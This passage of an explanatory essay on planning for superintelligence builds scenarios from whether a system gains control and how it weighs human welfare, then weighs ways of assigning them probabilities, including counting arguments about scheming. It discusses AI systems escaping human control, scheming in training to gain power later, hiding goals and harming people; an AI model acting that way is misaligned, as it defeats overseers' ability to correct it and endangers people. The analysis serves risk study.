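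A causal map can represent influences that are a matter of degree. Convergence Analysis describes one such map, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks* by Clarke and colleagues, in which 26 parameters affect the probability of an existential catastrophe directly or through one another. Each parameter has its own smaller model. An analyst can represent a policy as a change to one parameter and follow its effects through the map. For example, a treaty might reduce competition, which might give developers more time for testing, which might make an accident less likely.

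Such a map takes a lot of work to build, and it is only as accurate as the arrows in it. Convergence Analysis doubts that a fairly simple diagram could capture something so complex and unprecedented, and notes that safety engineers have moved away from simple chains of cause and effect. The map is probably more useful for showing where two experts disagree than for calculating a reliable probability.

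### Six scenarios from three dimensions

A small example shows how to build a set of scenarios when a superintelligence's values are unknown. A laboratory has built the world's only superintelligence but has not yet started it. The government must decide whether the laboratory may start the system now or must wait.

Since nobody could list everything the system might want, the example uses two properties that many different motives share and one property of the situation:

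- Control over the outcome can be yes or no. The system has control if at some point people can no longer stop or correct it, even if they all want to.
- The weight the system gives to human welfare can be none, some or dominant. None means that people's welfare makes no difference to what it does. Dominant means that people's welfare wins whenever it conflicts with the system's other aims. Some covers everything in between.
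- The system's aims, apart from any concern for people, can be bounded or open-ended. They are bounded if, beyond some point, more resources would not help it at all, even by making success more certain.

The last few words of that definition mean that Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips has an open-ended aim. Welfare here means what the people concerned would count as a good life, so a system that kept everyone in a drugged bliss they had never wanted would not be giving welfare dominant weight.

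The three dimensions give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The table lists each one with the name of its scenario after merging.

| Weight given to human welfare | No control, bounded aims | No control, open-ended aims | Control, bounded aims | Control, open-ended aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | People keep control | People keep control | No weight, bounded | No weight, open-ended |
| Some | People keep control | People keep control | Some weight, bounded | Some weight, open-ended |
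| Dominant | People keep control | People keep control | Welfare first | Welfare first |

Two combinations can share a scenario if the difference between them would not change the decision. The six combinations in which the system does not gain control therefore become one scenario, "People keep control". The system's motives still affect how much trouble it causes, but in all six, if the government lets the laboratory start the system and later regrets it, people can switch the system off or retrain it.

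This merger assumes that people could stop the system before it did terrible damage. Claude's security incidents in 2026 show that an AI can do harm without escaping human control, and a superintelligence could presumably do much more. If the government considers this danger serious, it should split the scenario by how much weight the system gives to human welfare, for a total of eight scenarios. A laboratory deciding how closely to monitor the system should also split it, because a system that puts people first needs less monitoring than one that ignores them.

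The two combinations in which the system has control and gives people's welfare dominant weight merge into one scenario, "Welfare first". The system's ambitions may be very large or small, but it gives way wherever they conflict with people's welfare, so people do well in both cases. Some people think losing control would be a catastrophe in itself, however well the system treated them. Barrett and Baum assume otherwise in their model, though they say they are not committed to that view. The disagreement does not affect the merger, because someone who objects to losing control would rate both combinations lower for the same reason. A planner who also worried about animals or life on other planets should keep the two combinations separate, since a system with open-ended aims might use up resources that other creatures need.

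The remaining four combinations should stay separate for this decision, because bounded and open-ended aims can lead to very different results for people. Suppose one system aims to compute a trillion digits of pi and another aims to compute as many as possible, and both give human welfare a little weight. Once the first has its trillion digits, it has no other use for the world's resources, so even a slight concern for people may be enough for it to treat them well. The second always has another use for those resources. Suppose it values a year of one person's good life as much as a million digits. If the resources needed to support that person for a year could produce a billion digits instead, it will choose the digits.

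People would do much better if the second system set aside a fixed share of its resources for them. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about twenty times the power that humanity uses today. *60+ Possible Futures* uses this idea in its entry on "Partly aligned AI", where a fraction of the system's resources is enough to give people a very good life. "Some weight, open-ended" therefore covers both comfortable and fatal futures. It also includes the pi future, because the system could use Earth for more digits but leaves it to people. The scenario would be worth splitting further if the planner could find out how the system made such trade-offs.

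A system that gives people no weight is dangerous even if its aims are bounded. In "No weight, bounded", it might remove people early so that they could not interrupt its work. But people might survive, because it might also need very little, finish its task and leave most of the world alone. In "No weight, open-ended", people would be very unlikely to survive for long, because the system would probably have a use for the land, energy and materials they depend on, and nothing in its values would stop it from taking them.

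All twelve combinations are internally consistent, but where people keep control of a system with open-ended aims, the planner should be able to explain how. For example, the system may be unable to escape its confinement. The number of combinations in a scenario doesn't indicate how likely the scenario is. "People keep control" fills half the table only because the planner chose to divide control into two values.

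The published lists provide a quick test of the set. "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, belongs in "People keep control" as long as people can switch it off. *60+ Possible Futures* has separate entries for a conscious and an unconscious AI that kills everyone to make paperclips, and both belong in "No weight, open-ended". A planner who thought the machine's experiences mattered might want to separate them, as Soares and Bensinger's scale does. But "Torturing AI", which takes revenge on people who did not help to create it, fits none of the six scenarios, because the weights leave out a value.

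## Finding what the set leaves out

An analyst could make room for "Torturing AI" by adding a catch-all class, "anything else", to the six scenarios. The list would then be a partition, a set of classes that do not overlap and together cover every outcome, because every outcome either fits one of the six scenarios or does not. But the list would be complete only by logic. To be complete in content, it would have to describe every kind of outcome that matters to the decision.

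The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem making a similar distinction. If two theorems of geometry contradict each other and one is false, the other must be true. But evidence that light is not a swarm of projectiles would not prove that it is a wave in some medium, because it might be something else.

A catch-all is of little use for testing plans. A family can test its savings against a lost job, but not against "something else". The government in the example can't judge whether a longer delay would help in the catch-all, because that depends on what goes wrong. Planners can use the catch-all as a reminder that the list may have gaps, and it may lead them to keep something in reserve, but they can't use it to work out what to prepare for.

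Gaps are also more likely when the scenarios involve an agent more intelligent than the people writing them. Yampolskiy discusses an idea from Arbital called strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent has this property if it can win by means that people did not imagine, could not invent and would not understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. One argument that a superintelligence would have it is that the people of the tenth century could not have contained those of the twentieth, although both had human brains. Another is that human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, so it probably has weaknesses that nobody has found. Surprises are less likely in well-understood subjects. For example, even a superintelligence shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry.

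These arguments are mostly about means, which matter less to some lists than to others. The six scenarios sort outcomes by control, weight and aims, so one of them would still fit a system that escaped by a trick nobody had imagined and then used up the Earth to calculate digits of pi. A fault tree that lists the ways containment could fail is much more likely to miss the trick. But even a planner with a good set of scenarios can be caught out, because a safeguard that blocks ten known escape routes may not block an eleventh.

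### What people do with an incomplete list

The best-known evidence on incomplete lists comes from *Fault Trees*, a 1978 paper by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. They showed some students a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with six kinds of cause, such as battery trouble, and a seventh category for all other problems. Other students saw the diagram with three of the six missing. They told both groups that the named causes were probably incomplete, then asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused.

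Students who saw the full diagram attributed 39% of delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to other problems. When the diagram omitted those three causes, "all other problems" should therefore have received 46.8%. The table, which uses figures from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, shows how much less it received.

| Who judged, and which causes were missing | "Other" with the full diagram | "Other" with causes missing | What "other" should have received |
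|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned most of the missing share to the causes they could still see. In the first group, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. An incomplete set of scenarios could therefore make a planner underestimate the total danger as well as misjudge where it lies.

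The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics' "other" category rose about 40% of the way to where it should have been, compared with 16% for students who saw the same incomplete diagram. But the two groups included only 29 mechanics. They also still missed more than half of the gap in a subject they knew extremely well, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence.

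In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations of the effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which category a cause belongs in (ambiguity), or trust the diagram to include everything important (credibility). An analyst could try to address these, respectively, by asking people to think of causes before showing them the list, defining the categories more carefully, and saying that the list is a rough draft.

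### Why detailed scenarios seem more likely

*Fault Trees* also found that people thought a cause mattered more when the diagram showed it as two branches. Support theory, proposed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, offers an explanation. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has some support, or felt evidence in its favour. A description's judged probability is its support divided by the total support for it and its alternative. Breaking a description into parts usually increases its support, because the parts bring to mind reasons that the general description did not.

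Suppose exactly one of three scenarios must happen, and each has a support of 3 when described in detail. Someone judging the first scenario compares it with "anything else", which might have a support of only 4, even though the other two scenarios total 6 when described separately. The judged probability is then 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or about 43%. If the person judges the other two the same way, the three probabilities add up to about 129%.

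In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported this problem among political experts. After some experts worked through detailed scenarios, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. Experts who drew on many different ideas were more prone to this than those committed to one big idea. Open-mindedness helps people imagine new scenarios, but it may also make those scenarios harder to dismiss.

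Extra detail can make a story seem more likely, although adding an event to a story can never raise its probability. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this error the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a story's probability by how well it matches their idea of how the world works. In one experiment, one group of forecasters judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. A second group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. Each person saw only one statement, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, the first group could not have taken theirs to mean a break without an invasion.

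One objection is that it was reasonable for the second group to give higher estimates, because their statement told them about a possible cause that the first group may not have considered. This is a good defence of the second group, but it means that the first group failed to imagine something important, just like the students with the incomplete diagram.

A vivid story about a superintelligence that cures cancer to win people's trust and then poisons the water supply is useful for testing safeguards. But it is less likely than the class of outcomes it belongs to, and it may distract planners from duller outcomes in the same class. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that found two newspapers published about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

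### Possibilities nobody has conceived

The missing items so far have been things that someone knew about, such as faulty ignition, but there may also be possibilities that nobody can currently think of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that this is a serious problem for science. Scientists often settle on a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is reliable only if they have considered all the plausible ones. In the past they often had not. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* gives the example of Newton's data, which general relativity could also have explained, though nobody thought of that theory until the twentieth century. Stanford concludes that today's scientists have probably missed serious alternatives too, and that we should not fully believe their most fundamental theories.

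A planner who says "none of our scenarios breaks this plan, so the plan is safe" is using the same kind of elimination. The conclusion holds only if the set includes every scenario that could break the plan.

Stanford's main examples are Charles Darwin and two other nineteenth-century biologists who studied heredity. Darwin did not consider that parents and children might resemble each other because of a common cause, the genetic material they share. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) discusses the objection that these are failures of individuals, since other scientists soon found the missing ideas and today's scientific community is much larger. Stanford replies that the range of possible theories may have no clear limit, so science might never exhaust it.

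Ruhmkorff doubts that the historical record shows this. Scientists may be bad at thinking of alternatives to their theories, but that doesn't mean there are always alternatives they have missed. Stanford's sample consists of theories that scientists later replaced, so it was bound to contain cases where nobody had thought of the alternative at the time. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) draws attention to the generality of Stanford's claim, which covers every field of science, past, present and future.

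These are good reasons to doubt that every list has an important gap, but they are less comforting when planning for a superintelligence. A scientific community can correct itself over decades, while a government that starts a superintelligence and loses control of it may discover the missing scenario only by living through it. The planner can also rely on a weaker claim than Stanford's, because even a modest chance of a serious gap may justify some caution when a decision can't be reversed.

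### Reasoning about a gap in advance

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that people take account of things they cannot describe all the time. For example, someone can compare an evening at home with going to a film festival in the hope of discovering a kind of film they have never heard of.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways of becoming aware of new possibilities, expansion and refinement. Suppose a tenant deciding whether to buy a flat has considered only whether the rent will go up. If she realises that her landlord might sell, she adds a possibility she had left out, which is expansion. If she realises that interest rates might change, she divides the possibilities she had already considered, which is refinement.

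Someone who suspects that their list of cases is incomplete can add a column marked "??" to the table they use to compare options. One of Steele and Stefánsson's examples is a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer to go ahead in every case they can describe but still decide against it because of the "??" column. Suppose going ahead is 10 points better than doing nothing in all the described cases, which together have a 90% probability, and 150 points worse in the remaining 10%. Going ahead is then worse on average by 6 points, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6.

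The 10% and the −150 are hard to estimate. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at how often similar ventures brought surprises, and whether these were good or bad. That record can be mixed. In the 1920s, Australia released a moth to eat an invasive cactus, and it worked, but some other animals released there to control pests did serious harm. For superintelligence, the closest cases are much less similar, so any such estimate is very rough.

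They also propose a rule called Awareness Reflection. If someone expects to become aware of new possibilities, and nothing else about their knowledge or rationality will change, their present probability for any claim should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Suppose a team puts the chance of an outcome outside its list at 10%, and thinks another month of searching is equally likely to leave this at 10% or raise it to 30%. The average is 20%, so the team should already use 20%. Steele and Stefánsson argue that someone who broke this rule could be led into a series of bets that was certain to lose money. The rule is useful to planners who find new dangers every time they look, but it only makes their estimates consistent and can't give them a good idea of what they will find.

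Philosophers disagree about what a catch-all means. Steele and Stefánsson deny that anyone can grasp "all the other ways the world might be", so their "??" stands only for what a person suspects they have left out. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends the usual kind of catch-all and holds that becoming aware of a possibility means learning to make finer distinctions. Either account would give the planner a "??" column. But a planner who suspects no gap would have no reason to add that column, so the practical problem is to find gaps before they matter.

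### Looking for gaps

One way to check the set is to suppose it has already failed and ask how. Slovic and colleagues' list of ways experts have overlooked disasters is a good source of prompts. For example, engineers may expect several safeguards to fail independently when one event could disable them all. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. In "People keep control", people might rely on an alarm and an off switch, but a system that could interfere with the computers running both might defeat them together.

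A planner who asks how the set could fail will also find a hidden assumption about who "people" are. If the laboratory's leaders used an obedient superintelligence to seize power, the outcome would fit "People keep control", but the government could no longer switch the system off. *60+ Possible Futures* lists this outcome as "Powergrab with AI". The example will assume that the laboratory obeys the government, but a real planner should probably give the power grab its own scenario.

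Another check is to involve people with different views. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that science is more objective when its participants bring a variety of values and assumptions, and the same is probably true of scenario work. A soldier, a nurse and a historian may notice different gaps. The fault-tree experiments suggest that they should write their own lists before they see the analyst's, because a finished list can make missing items harder to notice.

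Published lists can also reveal gaps, provided they are independent. *60+ Possible Futures* credits three of its entries to readers, including "Pious AI", which adopts a major religion. But the list was partly inspired by Tegmark's aftermath scenarios, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two samples, and the same calculation can estimate how many scenarios are missing. If one list has 20 scenarios, another has 15, and they share 10, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the lists contain 25, so about five are missing. If one list borrowed from the other, the overlap would be larger and the estimate too low. The calculation also assumes that every scenario is equally easy to think of, which is rarely true.

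Software can find combinations of events that people neglect. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that generates every outcome that a given set of possible events can produce within a limited number of steps. Given the relations between six countries at the start of 2021 and allowed up to five events, it produced eight scenarios, which included all three of the wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. Applied to shipping, it found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. These successes are less impressive because its designers chose the possible events after most of this had happened. Such a program can thoroughly search combinations of the events it is given, but it can't add an event that its designers left out.

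### The seventh scenario

The most direct check is to go through the dimensions one at a time and ask whether each has every value it could have. In the example, control passes this test because it is a yes-or-no question, and the system's other aims pass because they either have a limit or do not. (A system with no lasting aims would count as bounded, which is logical but easy to forget when writing the scenario.)

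The list of possible weights for human welfare is incomplete because it stops at zero. A system could give people's welfare negative weight, so that, other things being equal, it would prefer them to fare worse. Adding this possibility is an expansion in Steele and Stefánsson's sense, because the original list excluded it.

Adding a fourth value gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations, four of them new. In two of the new combinations the system does not gain control, so they join "People keep control", which now contains eight. The other two form a seventh scenario, "Negative weight". The table shows the scenarios in which the system gains control.

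| Weight given to human welfare | Bounded aims | Open-ended aims |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative weight | Negative weight |
| None | No weight, bounded | No weight, open-ended |
| Some | Some weight, bounded | Some weight, open-ended |
| Dominant | Welfare first | Welfare first |

The system's other aims matter when the weight is negative. Once a system with bounded aims has finished its task, even slight ill will might lead it to spend the world's resources on making people suffer. A system with open-ended aims might kill people quickly and return to pursuing those aims. But both combinations could include outcomes that the government would consider worse than extinction, so it can put them in the same scenario for this decision.

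A system that gives people no weight has no reason to make them suffer as an end in itself, but one that gives them negative weight might keep them alive to hurt them. Most people would probably prefer extinction to endless torture, though some think that any life is better than none. A set of scenarios that stopped at extinction would hide the difference between the two.

Such a system could exist without anyone wanting it. A programmer could get a minus sign wrong in the part of training that scores people's welfare, or training could produce hostility by accident. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, it made remarks about enslaving humans. This is weak evidence for the second possibility, because a model can express hostility without having a lasting goal of harming anyone.

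Terrible outcomes are also possible without ill will. In "Enslaving AI", another entry in *60+ Possible Futures*, the system enslaves people because their labour is still valuable. In "Human Simulation AI", it runs conscious simulations of billions of people to predict how humans will behave. Both systems could give human welfare no weight. A superintelligence would probably not need human workers for long, but it might have other uses for human minds. A planner should therefore not assume that extinction is the worst possible outcome in the two "No weight" scenarios.

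## Deciding whether to give the scenarios probabilities

The government in the example now has seven scenarios, and it would help to know how likely each one is. It could start with the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one, but the results depend on how the planner divides up the possibilities. The table shows the probability that a superintelligence in control gives human welfare no weight, under five ways of dividing the possibilities.

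| What the planner treats as equally likely | Probability of no weight |
|---|---|
| None, some | 1/2 |
| None, some, dominant | 1/3 |
| Negative, none, some, dominant | 1/4 |
| Every conceivable goal, counted separately | Close to 1 |
| Every number from 0 to 1, as the weight | 0 |

The fourth answer is close to 1 because nearly every goal anyone could write down is about something other than people, such as digits of pi or grains of sand. The last answer is 0 because zero is a single point among infinitely many. When the government added negative weight to its list, the probability of no weight fell from 1/3 to 1/4, although nobody had learned anything about the system.

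*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares this kind of reasoning to Bertrand's paradox, a geometry puzzle. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and the puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The puzzle has no single answer because "random" could mean any of these methods.

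The principle works well for dice, but Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that people make dice to land on each face equally often. Someone who knew nothing about dice might treat every orientation in space as equally likely, and so expect a die to land on a corner. We can safely give each face a probability of 1/6 because we know a lot about how dice land.

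### Counting possible goals

Some arguments about AI motives still rely on counting. The best-known concerns scheming, in which a model behaves well in training as a way to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out a strict version:

1. A model that gets high scores without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, for example, it has to want gold coins, high scores or something closely tied to them.
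2. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because good behaviour now would help it gain the power to pursue any of these.
3. So more of the possible models with high scores are schemers than are not.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't put most weight on this version, because training might favour one kind of model over another. He imagines guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might reasonably count types of food instead of restaurants. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there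 is reason to think training avoids it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that are capable of it and trained by methods like those of 2023, and describes the number as a gut estimate.

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10 to the power of 430 million sets of answers agree with all 992 examples. Almost all of these sets give wrong answers to most of the other sums. If counting these sets were a good way to predict what a network learns, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but such networks do learn to add.

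Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers produced networks that fail like this by rewarding them for doing badly on questions outside the training examples. The networks fitted the training examples almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the other questions. Ordinary training avoided such networks even though many were nearby. Belrose and Pope conclude that neither the strict nor the hazy version of the counting argument is evidence of scheming, and they put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

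One commenter on their essay replied that they had counted the wrong things. A simple pattern, such as correct addition, corresponds to many more settings of a network's internal numbers than a complicated one does, so if we count settings instead of sets of answers, we would predict that the network will learn to add. But that prediction depends mostly on the pattern being simple. Another commenter gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all of the countless possible values for its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

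A better reply is that a schemer would also do well on new questions. It would add correctly to hide its goal, so the success of ordinary networks at addition is little evidence that they aren't scheming. Belrose and Pope do offer some separate evidence, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. This is a reason to lower the estimate, but it seems much too weak to support 0.1%. They have shown that equal counting is a bad way to reach a high probability, but not that the probability is low.

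The power-seeking theorems discussed earlier also count possible goals, so they cannot supply the missing probabilities either.

### What would justify one way of counting

To choose among the rows of the first table, a planner needs facts about how the system came to have its goals. In a discussion following *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its author suggests that of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet legs are common among such animals because evolution often favours them. Someone who only counted the possible creatures would wrongly expect legs to be very rare.

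A critic in the same discussion replied that friendly goals are rare under almost any weighting of the possible goals, unless the weighting includes a lot of specific information about people. This is a fair point about a system built at random, but developers supply such information when they train a model on human writing and on examples of good behaviour. The important question is how much of that information ends up in the system's motives, which we can't learn by counting possible goals.

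Small changes in training can greatly change what a system learns. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a system trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. The problem went away when the researchers put the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training levels, even though the number of conceivable goals stayed the same.

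*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a more general way to use such facts. It considers how well a system with a given motive would do in training, and which motives training tends to produce for other reasons, such as simplicity. In a basic version of the model, three kinds of system can earn the highest scores: one that wants high scores, one that schemes for some long-term goal, and one with a mix of habits that suit each training task. A system with exactly the motives its developers intended may do slightly worse. For example, it may lose marks for writing correct code if a coding test contains a mistake.

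The behavioral selection model helps a planner decide which facts to look for. If the scoring is accurate and developers reject models that fail separate tests of their motives, the intended motives become more likely. If the scoring has many mistakes and training pushes very hard for high scores, those motives become less likely. But it does not convert these facts into probabilities, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them. That omission matters more for a superintelligence than for current AIs.

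### Asking experts

Planners who cannot calculate a probability often ask experts for one. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

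The median probability was 5% for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 10% for an extremely good one. Many people took both possibilities seriously. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

The survey also included direct questions about extinction, worded differently for different respondents. The table shows the results. The means come from the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

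| What might cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Mean | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

The answers to the second question should not be higher than the answers to the first. If people go extinct because they can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction, so the second event is a special case of the first. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. This looks like the effect in the diplomatic forecasts about Poland, where naming a cause made an outcome seem more likely.

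Other changes of wording have far larger effects. The same researchers thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put the date at 2116 when asked about every occupation. Grace and colleagues also mention a study in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question gave the odds of other rare events as examples.

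More discussion might be expected to bring people closer together, but it did not do so in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. This brought together experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading each other, and the debate ran for months. According to the tournament's report, which Convergence Analysis quotes, the participants exchanged millions of words but the two groups did not converge on the risk of extinction from AI. Their median estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report them, were:

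| Group | Number of people | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% |
| Experts on AI | Part of a group of 59 | 3% |
| Experts on nuclear or biological risks | Part of the same group | 2% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 15 | 4.75% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. It is hard to say which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and they have had no past cases of superintelligence to practise on. Experts know more about the technology, but people who expect AI to be dangerous may be more likely to study its dangers. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, which could reflect either knowledge or this selection effect.

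Only 15% of the researchers invited to that survey took part, and their answers are now three years old. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large survey of experts. Opinion can change quickly. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey just over a year before.

Individual estimates can be even further apart than the medians of these groups. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at 25%, while Belrose and Pope put it at 0.1% at most, though they were not answering exactly the same question. But both sides base their arguments on how training works, so a planner can check their reasons against evidence, which is harder to do with a survey's median.

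Even a perfect survey of this kind would not fill in the government's table. An answer of 5% for "extremely bad" does not distinguish "No weight, open-ended" from "Negative weight", a difference the government may care about a great deal.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Another way to get a number is to break an outcome into steps. Carlsmith's argument that AI might disempower humanity has six premises, which Thorstad lists. By 2070:

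1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still seem attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that have a high impact.
5. The problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
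6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

The planner estimates the probability of the first premise, then the probability of each later premise if all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six numbers. The product is about 26% (0.8⁶) if each estimate is 80%, and about 53% if each is 90%.

When multiplying the probabilities of several premises, it is easy to forget that each probability should assume the earlier premises are true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling AI is hard, and two bad events each have a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each event then has a 50% chance overall. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 41%, because the events tend to happen together. Multiplying the two overall chances would give only 25%.

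A common objection is that splitting a claim into many steps makes it seem less likely than it is. People are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Suppose a planner gives a premise 80%, then splits it into three smaller steps. To be consistent, the planner should give the steps about 93% on average. If the planner is unwilling to go above 80% and gives each step that figure, the combined probability falls to 51%, though the claim hasn't changed.

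The same method can make safety look unlikely. A story in which people avoid disaster might also need six things to go right, and if each has an 80% chance, the whole story again has a 26% chance. If disaster and safety are the only possibilities, their probabilities should add up to 100%, but these add up to 52%. This is partly because each chain describes only one route to its outcome. Humanity could lose control in a way that does not fit Carlsmith's premises, so multiplying the probabilities of those premises does not give the total probability of disaster from AI.

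Despite this objection, splitting a scenario into steps is useful. A single vivid story can make disaster seem too likely, and the splitting pushes the estimate back down. It also helps people find where they disagree. Two advisers whose totals are 5% and 50% may discover that they differ only about whether misaligned systems would seek power. Advisers can check their result by also estimating the total directly and building a chain for the opposite outcome, then looking for the mistake if the numbers conflict.

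### Using several sets of probabilities

A planner who has no good way to choose a single probability for a scenario can keep several, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities. In the example, suppose the government has two advisers. Adviser A trusts the laboratory's training and its off switch, and Adviser B trusts neither. The table shows invented probabilities for each adviser if the laboratory starts the system now.

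| Scenario | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | 60% | 20% |
| Welfare first | 24% | 8% |
| Some weight, bounded | 4% | 4% |
| Some weight, open-ended | 8% | 20% |
| No weight, bounded | 1% | 8% |
| No weight, open-ended | 2% | 38% |
| Negative weight | 1% | 2% |

Adviser A gives the last three scenarios a total probability of 4%, and Adviser B gives them 48%. If the government averaged the two columns, it would get a total of 26%, which neither adviser believes and which doesn't show how far apart they are.

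If the government keeps both columns, it can rely on whatever they have in common. Both advisers think "No weight, open-ended" is more likely than "Negative weight". They disagree about whether people will probably keep control, so the government should treat that as unsettled. If the government would refuse to start the system whenever the combined probability of the last three scenarios was above 2%, both advisers' numbers would lead it to refuse. If its limit were 10%, their numbers would lead to different decisions.

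Offering someone bets may reveal only a range of probabilities, though a critic might argue that it would reveal a single one. In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a commenter imagines someone who would be unaffected by a superintelligence and could win a billion dollars if it does not kill everyone, or lose one cent if it does. Refusing the bet would be absurd, but accepting it shows only that the person thinks the chance of survival is more than about one in 100 billion. The essay's author describes being unwilling to bet at odds near 50/50 and more willing as the odds become more extreme, which is how someone with a range of probabilities might behave.

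The main drawback of a range of probabilities is that it sometimes doesn't settle the decision, so the government needs a further rule to choose. The government also has to decide whose probabilities to include. The range will be too narrow if it leaves out a well-informed pessimist, but including everyone may widen it to 0% to 100%, which would rule out almost nothing.

A range from 0% to 100% also makes it impossible to learn from evidence. Suppose the laboratory runs a test and gets a result that is three times as likely if the system is not heading for one of the last three scenarios. Each adviser should then divide the odds of those scenarios by three. Adviser A's 4% falls to about 1%, and Adviser B's 48% falls to about 24%. But someone who started at 0% or 100% would stay there, so the test would not narrow the range.

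### Using no probabilities

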